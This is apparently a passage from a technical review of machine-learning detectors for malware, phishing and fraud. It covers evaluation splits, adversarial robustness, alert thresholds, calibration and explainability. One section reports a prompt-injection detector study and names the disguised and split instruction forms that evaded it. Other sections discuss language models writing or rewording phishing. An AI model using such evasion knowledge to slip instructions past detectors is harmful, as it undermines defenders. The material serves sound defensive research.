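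*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Miller and colleagues, 2025) updated the benchmark with 3.2 million files, including Android apps and PDF documents. LightGBM, trained on one year of files and tested on the following 12 weeks, detected 94.5% of the malware at a 1% false-positive rate. That is lower than in 2018, but the new dataset includes less obvious cases because five antivirus detections were now enough for a file to count as malware. Joyce and colleagues trained only LightGBM models, and the results of a 2018 network are weak evidence of how a current one would do on these files.

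They also collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. LightGBM's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test files to 0.572 when these evasive files replaced the ordinary malware. Part of the drop occurred because malware was rarer, making up only 2% of this test set instead of half. But the area was still 0.899 in another test, where malware made up less than 1% of the files and came from families absent from the training data. Rarity therefore can't explain most of the drop, and the evasive files were also hard for LightGBM to detect.

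## Testing on new sources, later data and altered messages

Joyce and colleagues kept the evasive malware files separate, so they could measure how LightGBM performs on them. Most studies of fraud in text instead shuffle all their messages, train on about 80% of them and test on the rest. This random split measures how well a model classifies more messages from the same collections. But an organisation needs to know how well the model will classify next year's mail, much of it from senders and criminals who are not in any dataset.

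### Why random splits flatter both kinds of model

Criminals often send one message to thousands of people, changing only the name or the link. A random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can recognise the test copies without learning much about phishing in general. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (Hamid, Jha and Rahimi, 2026) combined six public email collections and removed 408 exact duplicates, which left 82,078 emails. Stripping out links, addresses and formatting reduced the number of unique emails to 74,232, partly because some had no text left.

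Near-duplicates can inflate accuracy much more in some datasets than in others. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) covers six datasets of program files converted into images. Removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points on four of them and made no measurable difference on the other two, so readers can't correct published scores by subtracting a standard amount. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, leaves out test pages that closely resemble a training page. Criminals build many sites from the same kit, and researchers usually don't know which kit a site came from.

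Messages from one sender also resemble each other, even when none is a copy. A random split can put the same signature or invoice template in both the training and test sets. Word-count models and transformers can both learn that mail with a certain signature is safe, which improves the test score but doesn't help with a new supplier's first invoice. Researchers can avoid this by putting all of a sender's mail in either the training set or the test set.

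Neither fix prevents the shortcut that arises when each class comes from its own source, as with the Enron emails and the GPT-4 frauds. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes capping the number of messages from each source so that no single vocabulary dominates training. A cap doesn't remove the shortcut if a source still contains only one class.

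### Later messages

The first alternative is to train on messages sent before a certain date and test on later ones. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, trained classical models on phishing from 2005 to 2014. They tested the models on other emails from the same period and then on phishing from 2015 to 2024. The legitimate mail in both tests came from Enron.

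The table shows the best model for each of two kinds of input. Word2Vec gives a word the same embedding in every context, and the researchers averaged these embeddings over each email.

| Model | Recall, same period | Recall, later | Precision, same period | Precision, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest on TF-IDF | 94.1% | 74.1% | 98.3% | 91.5% |
| Small neural network on Word2Vec | 99.4% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 77.2% |

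Both models did much worse on the later mail, but they made different kinds of errors. The forest missed a quarter of the phishing emails and raised about 310 false alarms on 22,458 legitimate emails. The network missed only 7% of the phishing emails but raised about 1,240 false alarms. Despite this difference, their F1 scores were similar, at 82.7% for the forest and 84.4% for the network. Kulal and colleagues didn't test a transformer.

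Berjawi and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, tested their system on email from later years than the real email in its training data. The system combines DistilBERT with a random forest that scores the links in an email, and they trained it on real email from 2010 or earlier and on synthetic messages. Its F1 was 0.986 on a random split. On a separate phishing archive, F1 was 0.979 for 2017 but 0.925 for 2025, and recall fell from 99% to 91%. The decline wasn't steady, since the scores for 2015 and 2016 were also lower than for 2017.

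For every year, the legitimate mail in this test also came from Enron. Both studies therefore measure how phishing has changed, but not how many false alarms the models would raise on today's legitimate mail.

### New sources

A stricter test is to train on all sources but one and test on the one left out. Hamid and colleagues did this with a logistic regression whose inputs were the shares of an email's words in categories such as urgency, trust and authority. The model's AUC was 0.74 on a random split and ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 on held-out sources. Its accuracy on one held-out source was only 29%, so a threshold that works for five sources can be badly wrong for a sixth.

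Berjawi and colleagues ran the two parts of their system separately on new sources. The scores are F1, averaged over the two classes.

| System | Random split | New phishing archive | New spam archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest on links | 0.549 | 0.459 | 0.334 |
| DistilBERT on text | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| Both combined | 0.986 | 0.950 | 0.944 |

The transformer did better than the forest, but the forest received only links, so it had nothing to classify in an email without one. It did poorly even on familiar sources. The test therefore shows that text was more informative than links, but it is weak evidence of how trees and transformers compare when given the same information. The links were still useful, because the combined system stayed more than three points ahead of DistilBERT on all three tests.

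In *Phishing URL Detection and Interpretability With Machine Learning*, Yi, Omotosho and Balogun (2026) tested three tree models on several datasets of web addresses. The training dataset had 11,430 addresses, half of them phishing, with 87 features such as the length of the address, the age of the domain and whether Google had indexed the page. The second dataset had 19,431 addresses.

| Model | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, second dataset |
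| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| LightGBM | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| XGBoost | 95.8% | 92.1% |

False alarms caused almost all of the boosted models' loss of accuracy. LightGBM flagged about 3% of legitimate addresses in the original test and 13% in the second dataset, while XGBoost's rate rose from about 4% to 12%. Both models caught a slightly larger share of phishing addresses than in the original test. A higher threshold might therefore have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but choosing it would have required labelled addresses from the new source.

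LightGBM reached 99.0% accuracy on a third dataset, but that dataset was probably the original collection under another name. It has 11,481 addresses and 87 features, almost the same as the training collection. LightGBM was right about 99.5% of the addresses it had trained on and 96.8% of those in its original test set, so a mixture of four parts training data and one part test data would also give 99.0%. Anyone testing on a second dataset should first check it for overlap with the first.

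Yi and colleagues also tested their models on 4,009 phishing addresses from a fourth source. LightGBM had been more accurate than XGBoost on the original test set, but it missed 11% of these addresses, while XGBoost missed less than 1%. Which of these two kinds of boosted trees works better can therefore depend on the source.

### New kinds of attack

Researchers can also leave one type of attack out of the training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) used this approach for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process, such as a web page or an email. The detector was a fine-tuned transformer, and the 5,441 prompts were generated from templates.

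On a random split, the detector classified every test prompt correctly. About 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt, and every type of attack in the test had also appeared in training. In a stricter test, Akhi withheld three types of attack from training: disguised instructions, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. The detector still caught every attack of a familiar type, but only 18% of the disguised ones.

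Akhi also scored a rule that labels every prompt malicious:

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "malicious" | 66.0% | 79.5% | 418 of 418 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 75.5% | 77.9% | about 24 of 418 |

The rule has the higher F1 even though it is useless, because F1 gives no credit for letting harmless prompts through. If p is the share of threats in the test set, flagging everything gives:

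F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

Here p is 0.66, so the rule gets an F1 score of 79.5% without reading any prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were malicious, it would get 0.2%. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader also knows the rule's score on the same test. The result doesn't make the rule a better choice than the transformer for an organisation, since the rule would block every user.

Adding 24 examples of the disguised and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those attack types and harmless prompts. But the detector also learned a new shortcut, treating the disguise itself as malicious, because the training data contained no harmless examples of it. When Akhi tested harmless instructions in disguised forms, the share classified correctly dropped from 92% to 9%.

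Other training methods carry the same risk. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* describes adding random character errors to about a quarter of the phishing messages but only a twelfth of the legitimate ones. This can help a model recognize misspelled phishing, but it also makes spelling errors a cue for phishing.

### Altered messages

The last test changes the wording or spelling of messages while keeping them readable. The most direct comparison is in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, from July 2026. Ahmed and Pourmoafi took 82,255 emails from the same six collections Hamid and colleagues used. They trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF values and fine-tuned DistilBERT, then ran both models on three test sets.

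| Test set | Emails | Logistic regression, accuracy | DistilBERT, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random split | 16,451 | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Synthetic phishing | 5,000 | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Altered emails | 275 | 64.0% | 63.6% |

On the random split, the two models missed almost the same share of phishing, but DistilBERT scored higher because it raised about half as many false alarms. On the 5,000 synthetic phishing emails, DistilBERT caught about 200 more than the other model. That set contained no legitimate mail, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

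The altered emails came from an earlier study, in which researchers used automated tools to change words and characters. The results on these emails look like successful evasion, but most of the errors were false alarms:

| | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing missed, of 163 | 21 | 15 |
| Legitimate emails flagged, of 112 | 78 | 85 |

Logistic regression detected 87% of the altered phishing emails and DistilBERT detected 91%, both slightly higher than their rates on the synthetic phishing. However, they also wrongly flagged 70% and 76% of the legitimate emails, respectively. Their F1 scores, 74.2% for logistic regression and 74.8% for DistilBERT, were not noticeably better than the 74.4% that would result from flagging all 275 emails as phishing.

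We can't tell how much of this failure the alterations caused. Ahmed and Pourmoafi didn't test the original versions of the 275 emails, which came from a source that neither model had trained on. The models might have flagged most of the legitimate emails even without the alterations. Testing each email before and after the change would separate the effect of the alterations from the effect of the new source.

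The study also doesn't establish that the models are equally robust. Both models were right about 151 emails, and both were wrong about 75. Only the logistic regression was wrong about another 24, and only DistilBERT was wrong about another 25. McNemar's χ² is therefore zero, but the 95% interval for DistilBERT's lead runs from −5.4 to 4.6 points, so either model could be meaningfully better. The study also trained each model only once, with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). In Akhi's test with withheld attacks, the transformer's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across three seeds.

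Ahmed and Pourmoafi looked for the cues behind the models' decisions using SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one email. On the altered emails they examined, the two models had no top-ranked cues in common. The logistic regression relied on words such as "click", "account", "http" and "thanks", while DistilBERT's cues were more scattered and included names. The models still shared 75 errors, so different cues don't guarantee different mistakes. The researchers examined only selected emails and used a different version of SHAP for each model, which may explain part of the contrast.

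Cleaning the text can undo some alterations. In one test by Kulal and colleagues, small spelling changes got 431 of 443 phishing emails past a logistic regression on Word2Vec embeddings. After a program corrected the spelling and separated words that ran together, the model recognised 406 of the 431. In a similar test with ordinary cleaning, it recognised only 67 of 423.

However, the attack targeted the classifier without the spelling corrector. A criminal who could test messages against the whole system would keep the changes that survive correction. The corrector changes at most two letters in a word, so it couldn't turn "Pmnt" into "payment", which has three more letters. The corrector improved every TF-IDF model on the later phishing, but lowered the F1 of the best Word2Vec model from 86.6% to 84.4%.

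### Phishing written or reworded by language models

Language models can write phishing emails without the clumsy grammar that once made phishing easier to recognize. Kulal and colleagues tested their classical models on 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama 3. The TF-IDF models detected 67 to 85% of them, and most of the Word2Vec models detected at least 90%.

With spelling correction, all five TF-IDF models caught a slightly larger share of these emails than of the human-written phishing from 2015 to 2024. For these models, text from a language model was apparently no harder to detect than text from a later period. But the test was fairly easy. The prompts asked for well-known brands and misleading links, both common signs of phishing, and the researchers kept only the most convincing of about 300 emails. The test included no legitimate mail, so we don't know how many false alarms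 came with the high recall.

Rewording existing phishing emails gives a cleaner test because the same emails can be compared before and after. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) presents such results from an earlier study. The larger losses in the last column occurred when the rewording language model had examples to follow.

| Detector | Accuracy, original emails | Loss after simple rewording | Loss after rewording with examples |
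| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 97.2% | 5.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Logistic regression | 96.8% | 6.1 points | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4, prompted | 98.5% | 3.2 points | 4.2 points |

GPT-4 was more resistant to rewording than the classical models, but their accuracy didn't collapse. Not every language model shares GPT-4's advantage. In their own tests, Thapa and colleagues found that small prompted models were between 49% and 81% accurate on unaltered emails, which is lower than the classical models' accuracy on reworded ones.

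In the much-cited *David versus Goliath* (2024), Greco, Desolda and colleagues calculated 30 text features for 1,000 phishing emails written by people and 1,000 written by a language model. Logistic regression distinguished the two groups with 99.0% accuracy, XGBoost with 97.5% and a small neural network with 99.8%. Thapa and colleagues cite this as evidence that small models can detect phishing written by language models, but every email in the study was phishing, so the classifiers learned only to tell whether a person or a language model wrote it.

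Even for that task, the high scores may not carry over to other sources, because the human emails came from only two archives and one tool generated all the others from variations of a single prompt. Evidence that a language model wrote an email is also a poor sign of fraud once honest employees use language models to draft their emails too.

### Whether either kind is more robust

These tests don't show that either kind of model is generally more robust. DistilBERT did better than a linear model on synthetic phishing and about the same on altered emails. None of the studies here compares boosted trees with a transformer on the same altered messages. In Dugan and colleagues' tests, both the fine-tuned network and XGBoost on style features did much worse on texts from new sources. The choice of inputs and training examples often mattered more than the kind of model. Two dozen training examples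 raised a transformer's accuracy on new attacks by 30 points, and changing from TF-IDF to Word2Vec greatly improved the classical models' recall on later phishing.

Feature-based models make it easier to see why they might fail on new data. Hamid and colleagues began with 14 word categories and found unusually large weights on three of them: technical discussion, marketing and sexual content. Technical discussion occurred almost only in legitimate emails, which suggested that the model was learning the collections' topics. They removed all three categories before relying on the model. Finding such a problem in DistilBERT would require a post-hoc explanation or a test on another source.

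A feature list also makes faulty inputs easier to find. Yi and colleagues' second dataset had 86 features instead of 87, and they filled missing values with zeros or empty text. If the missing feature were the age of the domain, a zero would make every website look newly registered. An engineer can find this error without waiting for labels by comparing each column's average in the old and new data. The same check on a transformer's embeddings can show that the messages have changed, but not what changed in them.

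A feature list can't reveal a cue that nobody included, such as a new way of asking for money. To find the new wording, someone has to read the messages that the detector let through.

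## Setting the alert threshold and combining models

The alert threshold determines how many flagged messages someone has to read. Most software flags a message when the estimated probability of fraud is above 50%. That makes sense only if a missed fraud and a false alarm are equally bad.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an email is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of flagging a legitimate email and C_FN the cost of letting a fraudulent one through. Flagging the email costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and letting it through costs p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

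p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Adjei and Ayivor put the cost of a false alarm at $25 and the cost of a missed fraud at $137,000, so the alert threshold is 25 ÷ (25 + 137,000), or about 0.02%. At that threshold, an email with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being fraudulent should go to a reviewer.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general rule that includes the costs of correct decisions. Reviewing a flagged email costs $25 whether or not it is fraudulent, so the threshold should be 25 ÷ 137,000. The difference is trivial here, but if a missed fraud cost only $100, the general rule would raise the threshold from 20% to 25%.

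The threshold can also depend on the amount at stake. In Elkan's example, a bank loses $20 by refusing a legitimate card payment and gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

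### Calibrated probabilities

The rule only works if the model's probabilities are calibrated. This means that of the emails the model gives a 10% probability of fraud, about 10% are fraudulent. A model can rank emails perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if every probability it gives is half what it should be.

Malik and colleagues measured the calibration of four models in two ways. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of phishing and y is 1 for phishing and 0 for legitimate mail. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of phishing when emails are sorted into ten groups by predicted probability. Jev 1.13 did best, with a Brier score of 0.170 and a calibration error of 0.159, so its probabilities were off by about 16 percentage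 points on average. Llama 4 Maverick was off by 22 points. Errors this large make the probabilities unsuitable for a threshold of 0.02%.

Even a good result on these measures would be little evidence that the scores are accurate near so low a threshold. The calibration error is calculated with all emails scored between 0% and 10% in one group. To check whether about one in 5,000 emails scored at 0.02% is fraudulent, an organisation would need tens of thousands of emails with roughly that score, and Adjei and Ayivor had 1,586 test emails. They report a Brier score of 0.0016 but don't say which model it is for. It can't be CatBoost's if that model's 81 errors came from a 50% threshold, because each would add at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors, making the average at least 0.013.

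Two corrections can help. Platt scaling, which the *AURA* system uses, fits an S-shaped curve that turns raw scores into probabilities, using labelled emails kept out of training. Elkan's correction adjusts for a different base rate. It is easiest to state in odds, p ÷ (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

The table applies it to a model trained on equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails.

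| Probability from the model | Corrected, if 2% of mail is phishing | Corrected, if 0.1% is phishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 67% | 9% |

The formula assumes that phishing and legitimate emails each look the same as they did in training and that only their proportions have changed. The tests on new sources and later mail give plenty of reason to doubt this.

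### Why the cost rule floods reviewers

If an organisation receives 50,000 emails a day and 2% are phishing, each email's probability of being phishing is about 110 times the 0.02% threshold before a detector analyses it. The rule therefore sends the email to review unless the detector provides very strong evidence that it is legitimate. Reviewing all 50,000 emails at $25 each would cost $1.25 million a day.

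Adjei and Ayivor's optimisation set the threshold for letting an email through at about zero. They acknowledge that their cost model leaves out analysts' workload and fatigue, and that large organisations may need a higher threshold.

The arithmetic is correct, since preventing one loss of $137,000 would pay for 5,480 reviews, but $137,000 is too high as the average cost of a missed fraud. It comes from FBI complaint data, which covers frauds that victims reported, while most fraudulent emails that reach an inbox never lead to a payment. If each of the 1,000 daily phishing emails cost $137,000, this one organisation would stand to lose $50 billion a year, whereas the FBI recorded about $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, according to figures that Malik and colleagues cite. If one missed fraud in 100 led to a loss of $137,000, the average cost would be $1,370 and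 the threshold would be 1.8%.

The $25 figure is also misleading because it applies only when another reviewer is available. A team that can read only 1,500 alerts a day needs a daily limit as well as a cost threshold. The simplest approach is to rank emails by probability, or by probability times the amount at stake, and review the top 1,500 that also pass the cost threshold. Since emails arrive throughout the day, the organisation would set the cutoff from recent weeks' scores and adjust it when volumes change.

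Managers can use the resulting cutoff to decide whether to hire another reviewer. If the limit raises the threshold to 5%, the organisation is acting as if a review cost 0.05 × C_FN, or $68.50 if a missed fraud costs $1,370. Hiring another reviewer is worthwhile if it would cost less than $68.50 per email.

Some systems save reviewers' time by blocking the most suspicious emails automatically. Adjei and Ayivor propose two thresholds, with automatic delivery below the lower one, automatic blocking above the upper one and manual review in between. However, they assign a cost of $25 both to a review and to blocking a legitimate email. Blocking an email that has probability p of being malicious then costs (1 − p) × $25 on average, which is less than the cost of a review unless p is zero, so a review would never be the cheapest option under their formula. Reviews make sense only if wrongly blocking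 an email costs more than reading it. If a wrongly blocked email cost $500, for example because a customer's order went unanswered, the organisation should block automatically only when p is above 95%.

They also propose sending any email under 15 words for review if it contains a financial keyword. They designed this safeguard after the Johns-Deleon email got through, but it would catch that email only if the keyword list included "Pmnt".

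### False alerts at a realistic base rate

For the same organisation, a small difference in accuracy can matter a lot. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, the July 2026 study comparing a logistic regression with DistilBERT, includes false-positive rates on unaltered emails. The table applies each model's rates to 1,000 phishing and 49,000 legitimate emails a day.

| | Logistic regression on TF-IDF | DistilBERT |
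| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in the study | 98.59% | 99.04% |
| False-positive rate | 1.57% | 0.68% |
| Phishing caught per day | 987 | 988 |
| False alerts per day | 769 | 333 |
| Precision | 56% | 75% |

The models differ by only 0.45 points in accuracy, but the logistic regression raises more than twice as many false alerts. At $25 each, the 436 extra alerts would cost about $10,900 a day. A higher threshold would remove some of them but let more phishing through.

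Organisations that don't want to estimate costs often fix the false-positive rate instead. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* did this for four models on 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. With thresholds set to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%, the models caught 79 to 83% of the fraud. Logistic regression had the highest precision, at 19%, so about four in five of its alerts were false. Precision was low because fraud was so rare that 1% of the legitimate transactions is nearly six times the number of fraudulent ones.

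A threshold chosen on one collection of mail may also produce a very different false-positive rate on another. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on legitimate mail from around 2002, then ran the detectors on a collection from 2025. Three trained classifiers each flagged 20 to 23% of the legitimate emails in the newer collection. In the example above, that would mean 10,000 to 11,000 false alerts a day instead of 490. Setting the threshold above the score of every legitimate email in the older sample still left false-positive rates of 9 to 14% on the 2025 mail.

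The classifiers still ranked the new emails well, with AUCs of 0.977 to 0.989, but their thresholds were in the wrong place. When Hakim and colleagues chose thresholds on the new mail, the same classifiers caught 66 to 74% of the phishing at an actual rate of 1%.

They also built a detector that scores an email by its similarity to known phishing, along with some fixed rules. It uses legitimate mail only to set its threshold. It caught 86% of the phishing and flagged 5.4% of the legitimate emails, which was still above the target but much closer to it. The share of legitimate emails flagged rose to 27% when the mail used to set the threshold came from a single academic mailing list.

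An organisation should therefore set the threshold on a fairly large sample of its own legitimate mail. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 legitimate emails, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. If it flags 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

### Running costs

Tree-based models are much faster than transformers, but the saving is small compared with the cost of reviewing alerts. The literature review *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) found that fraud papers using language models usually treat speed, cost and calibration as secondary, though a few studies give figures.

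| Model | Time per email | Cost per million emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CatBoost, ordinary processor | 0.9 ms | negligible |
| DistilBERT, graphics processor | 7.4 ms | about $1.50–3 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.6 s | $15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, prompted | 1.3 s | $102 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 4.6 s | $64 |

The first two rows come from Adjei and Ayivor, the next two from Malik and colleagues, and the last from Hakim and colleagues. Malik and colleagues gave their models only short records instead of whole emails, so the models' costs would be higher in normal use.

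Adjei and Ayivor underestimate the cost of running DistilBERT. They calculate that an organisation processing 100,000 emails an hour would need about 205 hours of graphics-processor time a year, costing $150 to $300. But at 7.4 milliseconds each, 100,000 emails take 740 seconds, or about 12 minutes of every hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to about 1,800 hours. Their figure covers only about 1,000 hours of operation. Their CatBoost figure of 25 hours has the same error and should be about 215.

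At the assumed prices, 1,800 hours of processor time cost $1,300 to $2,600. Renting the processor all year, including idle time, would cost about $6,400 to $12,800. The organisation with 50,000 emails a day would need the processor for only six minutes daily, and DistilBERT's lower false-positive rate would save it $10,900 a day in reviews. Even Llama 3.3 70B would cost it only about $1,200 a year, the price of 46 reviews. For email, an organisation should choose the model that gives reviewers the least unnecessary work at the recall it needs, and ignore the 6.5-millisecond difference in processing time.

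A five-second delay is harmless for most emails but far too long for a card payment that needs an answer within 250 milliseconds. Some companies also have no graphics processors where the filter runs. Using a commercial language model usually means sending the text of emails to another company, which privacy rules may forbid even if the model is cheap.

### Passing uncertain cases on

In a cascade, a cheap model decides the easy cases and passes the rest to a more expensive one. *AURA* begins with a random forest that scores the links in an email. It sends every email without links to DistilBERT, along with any email whose score is too uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

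U = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy U is 0 when p is 0% or 100%, and 1 when p is 50%. The system passes an email on when U is at least 0.5, which happens when p is between about 11% and 89%. It also has thresholds of 20% and 80% for p, but they never change the outcome, because any email with U below 0.5 already has a p below about 11% or above about 89%.

Using the same range on both sides of 50% makes sense when a missed detection and a false alarm cost the same, which isn't the case for fraud. An email with a 10% probability of being malicious would go straight to the recipient without DistilBERT processing its text. If a missed fraud costs $1,370 on average, delivering that email has an expected cost of $137, while skipping DistilBERT saves only a few milliseconds of computation. A cascade for fraud should let an email through early only when its probability of being malicious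 is below the cost threshold. Berjawi and colleagues acknowledge that criminals can also exploit the design by using harmless-looking links to keep DistilBERT from processing the text.

The system passed on 77% of emails in one outside test and 45% in the other. For the full system to reach its F1 of 0.944 in the second test, the random forest would have had to classify most of the remaining 55% correctly. That is hard to explain, because the random forest alone had an F1 of only 0.334 on the emails in that test, about what a classifier gets by giving every email the same label.

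Hakim and colleagues tested a cascade that raises an alert only when their similarity detector and a prompted language model both flag an email. This reduces false alarms but can miss fraud that only one of them flags. In the detector's worst case, the cascade cut the false-positive rate from 27% to 4.7%. Across all settings, the cascade's rate was between 2.7% and 4.7%, above the 2% limit they had set in advance.

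The two stages often made the same mistakes. The language model alone flagged 6 to 8% of legitimate emails, and in the most selective setting only 14% of legitimate emails reached it, so about 1% would have triggered an alert if the two stages' errors had been unrelated. In the least selective setting, 54% of legitimate emails went to the language model, which undermines much of the privacy benefit. With a stronger language model, the cascade usually did no better than that model alone.

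### Voting

Voting similarly treats disagreement between models as a sign that a message is difficult to classify. In *Scam Shield*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) ran each message through XGBoost, a random forest, a single decision tree and a method that compares it with the most similar training messages. If all four agreed, the system used their answer. Otherwise, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B classified the message. On reworded scams and ordinary messages, accuracy rose from 87% with Llama alone to 90% with the combined system, precision from 89% to 95%, and recall from 82% to 85%. The average time per message on a laptop fell from 1.91 to 0.83 seconds.

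The improvement suggests that the simpler models were right about some messages that Llama got wrong. One of them, which compares each message with similar ones, reached 86% accuracy alone, so Llama added less than one might expect from the design.

When two models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In the July 2026 study, the logistic regression and DistilBERT both misclassified 75 of the 275 altered emails, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have reached only 73% accuracy. A third of the answers they agreed on were wrong, and a reviewer who saw only the disagreements would have missed those errors. Ahmed and Pourmoafi suggest that combining the two models might help, but they did not test it.

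### Trees that defer hard cases

The combinations described above save computation or improve accuracy. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) presents one that makes decisions easier to read. The model is a short sequence of small decision trees. Each leaf either gives an answer or defers the case to the next tree, and the last tree can defer to a black box such as XGBoost.

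Training minimises the sum of three things:

errors + η × number of deferred cases + τ × number of splits

The constants η and τ set the penalties for deferring a case and for using a longer tree. Suppose 500 emails land in one leaf and η is 0.02. Deferring them adds a penalty of 10, so the leaf should defer only if the black box would make at least 11 fewer errors on them than the leaf's best answer. A higher η leaves more cases to the readable tree but lowers accuracy somewhat.

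A black box trained only on the deferred cases would have few examples and could easily memorise them. Heile and colleagues therefore keep the other cases in training but weight each one less the further it is from the deferred cases. They tested the method on tables of measured properties, including three security datasets, and let it defer at most 25% of cases.

| Dataset | Single small tree | Deferring trees with XGBoost | XGBoost alone |
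| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Spam email | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Android malware | 96.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |

Small trees made at least three quarters of the decisions, yet accuracy was within 0.3 points of XGBoost on all three datasets. Across all 25 datasets, the method came within two points of XGBoost when it could defer about 40% of cases. With up to 50% deferred, a case passed through at most 7.5 questions on average in the readable part, compared with as many as 4,360 for one email in Adjei and Ayivor's CatBoost model.

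These results support Rudin's view that much of a black box's complexity is unnecessary for most cases. But a single small tree was not enough, since it made over 50% more errors than XGBoost on the phishing and spam data. The study counted a missed fraud and a false alarm as one error each, so an organisation would have to weight them by cost before using the method for fraud.

The method works with any black box, so a fine-tuned transformer could replace XGBoost. Short trees would handle the cases where named features are enough, and the transformer would process the text of the rest. Messages like the one about Johns-Deleon would probably all go to the transformer. Heile and colleagues did not test this combination.

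### Measuring what stays interpretable

The basic measure is the deferral rate, the share of cases that the interpretable component passes on. But a decision made early is not always interpretable, as a comparison of the three systems shows.

| System | Settled before the last stage | Can a person follow those decisions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AURA* | 23% and 55% in two tests | No, the forest has 200 trees and uses embeddings of the links |
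| *Scam Shield* | at least 57%, judging by the time saved | No, most of the four models are too complex |
| Deferring trees | at least 75% | Yes |

A single deferral rate can mislead because most emails are legitimate. Suppose small decision trees let through 40,000 of the 50,000 daily emails and defer the other 10,000 to a transformer, which then raises every alert. The trees make 80% of the decisions, but nobody can follow the reasoning behind any of the alerts. An organisation should therefore calculate the share of decisions made by the trees separately for all emails, for alerts and for missed frauds discovered later. Analysts and customers mainly need the figure for alerts.

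The organisation should measure these figures on its own mail, at the real base rate of phishing. A test set that is half phishing overstates how often the system receives a suspicious email, and *AURA*'s deferral rate differed by 32 points between two collections. The organisation can track the overall deferral rate every day because calculating it requires no labels. A sudden rise means that the readable rules are leaving more messages unsettled, and someone should read a sample of them.

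## Explaining a single alert

When a small decision tree raises an alert, an analyst can read the tests that led to it. XGBoost and DistilBERT only give a score, so the analyst needs a post-hoc explanation of which cues raised the score. The two most common methods, SHAP and LIME, both assign a number to each cue, but these numbers measure different things.

### Dividing a score between two cues

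Suppose a detector uses two cues, urgent wording (A) and a request for payment (B). It gives an email with neither cue a 0.02 probability of fraud. The probability is 0.10 with only A, 0.20 with only B, and 0.80 with both.

The two cues together raise the score by 0.78, but urgency's share depends on which cue is added first. Urgency adds 0.08 to an email with no other cue and 0.60 to one that already requests payment. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a game among its players, averages each cue's contribution over all possible orders.

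| Order | A adds | B adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| B first | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.34 | 0.44 |

For any number of cues, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of cue i, M is the number of cues, and S is any set of cues without i. The function v(S) gives the score when only the cues in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the cues in S come before i. With two cues, this share is always one half.

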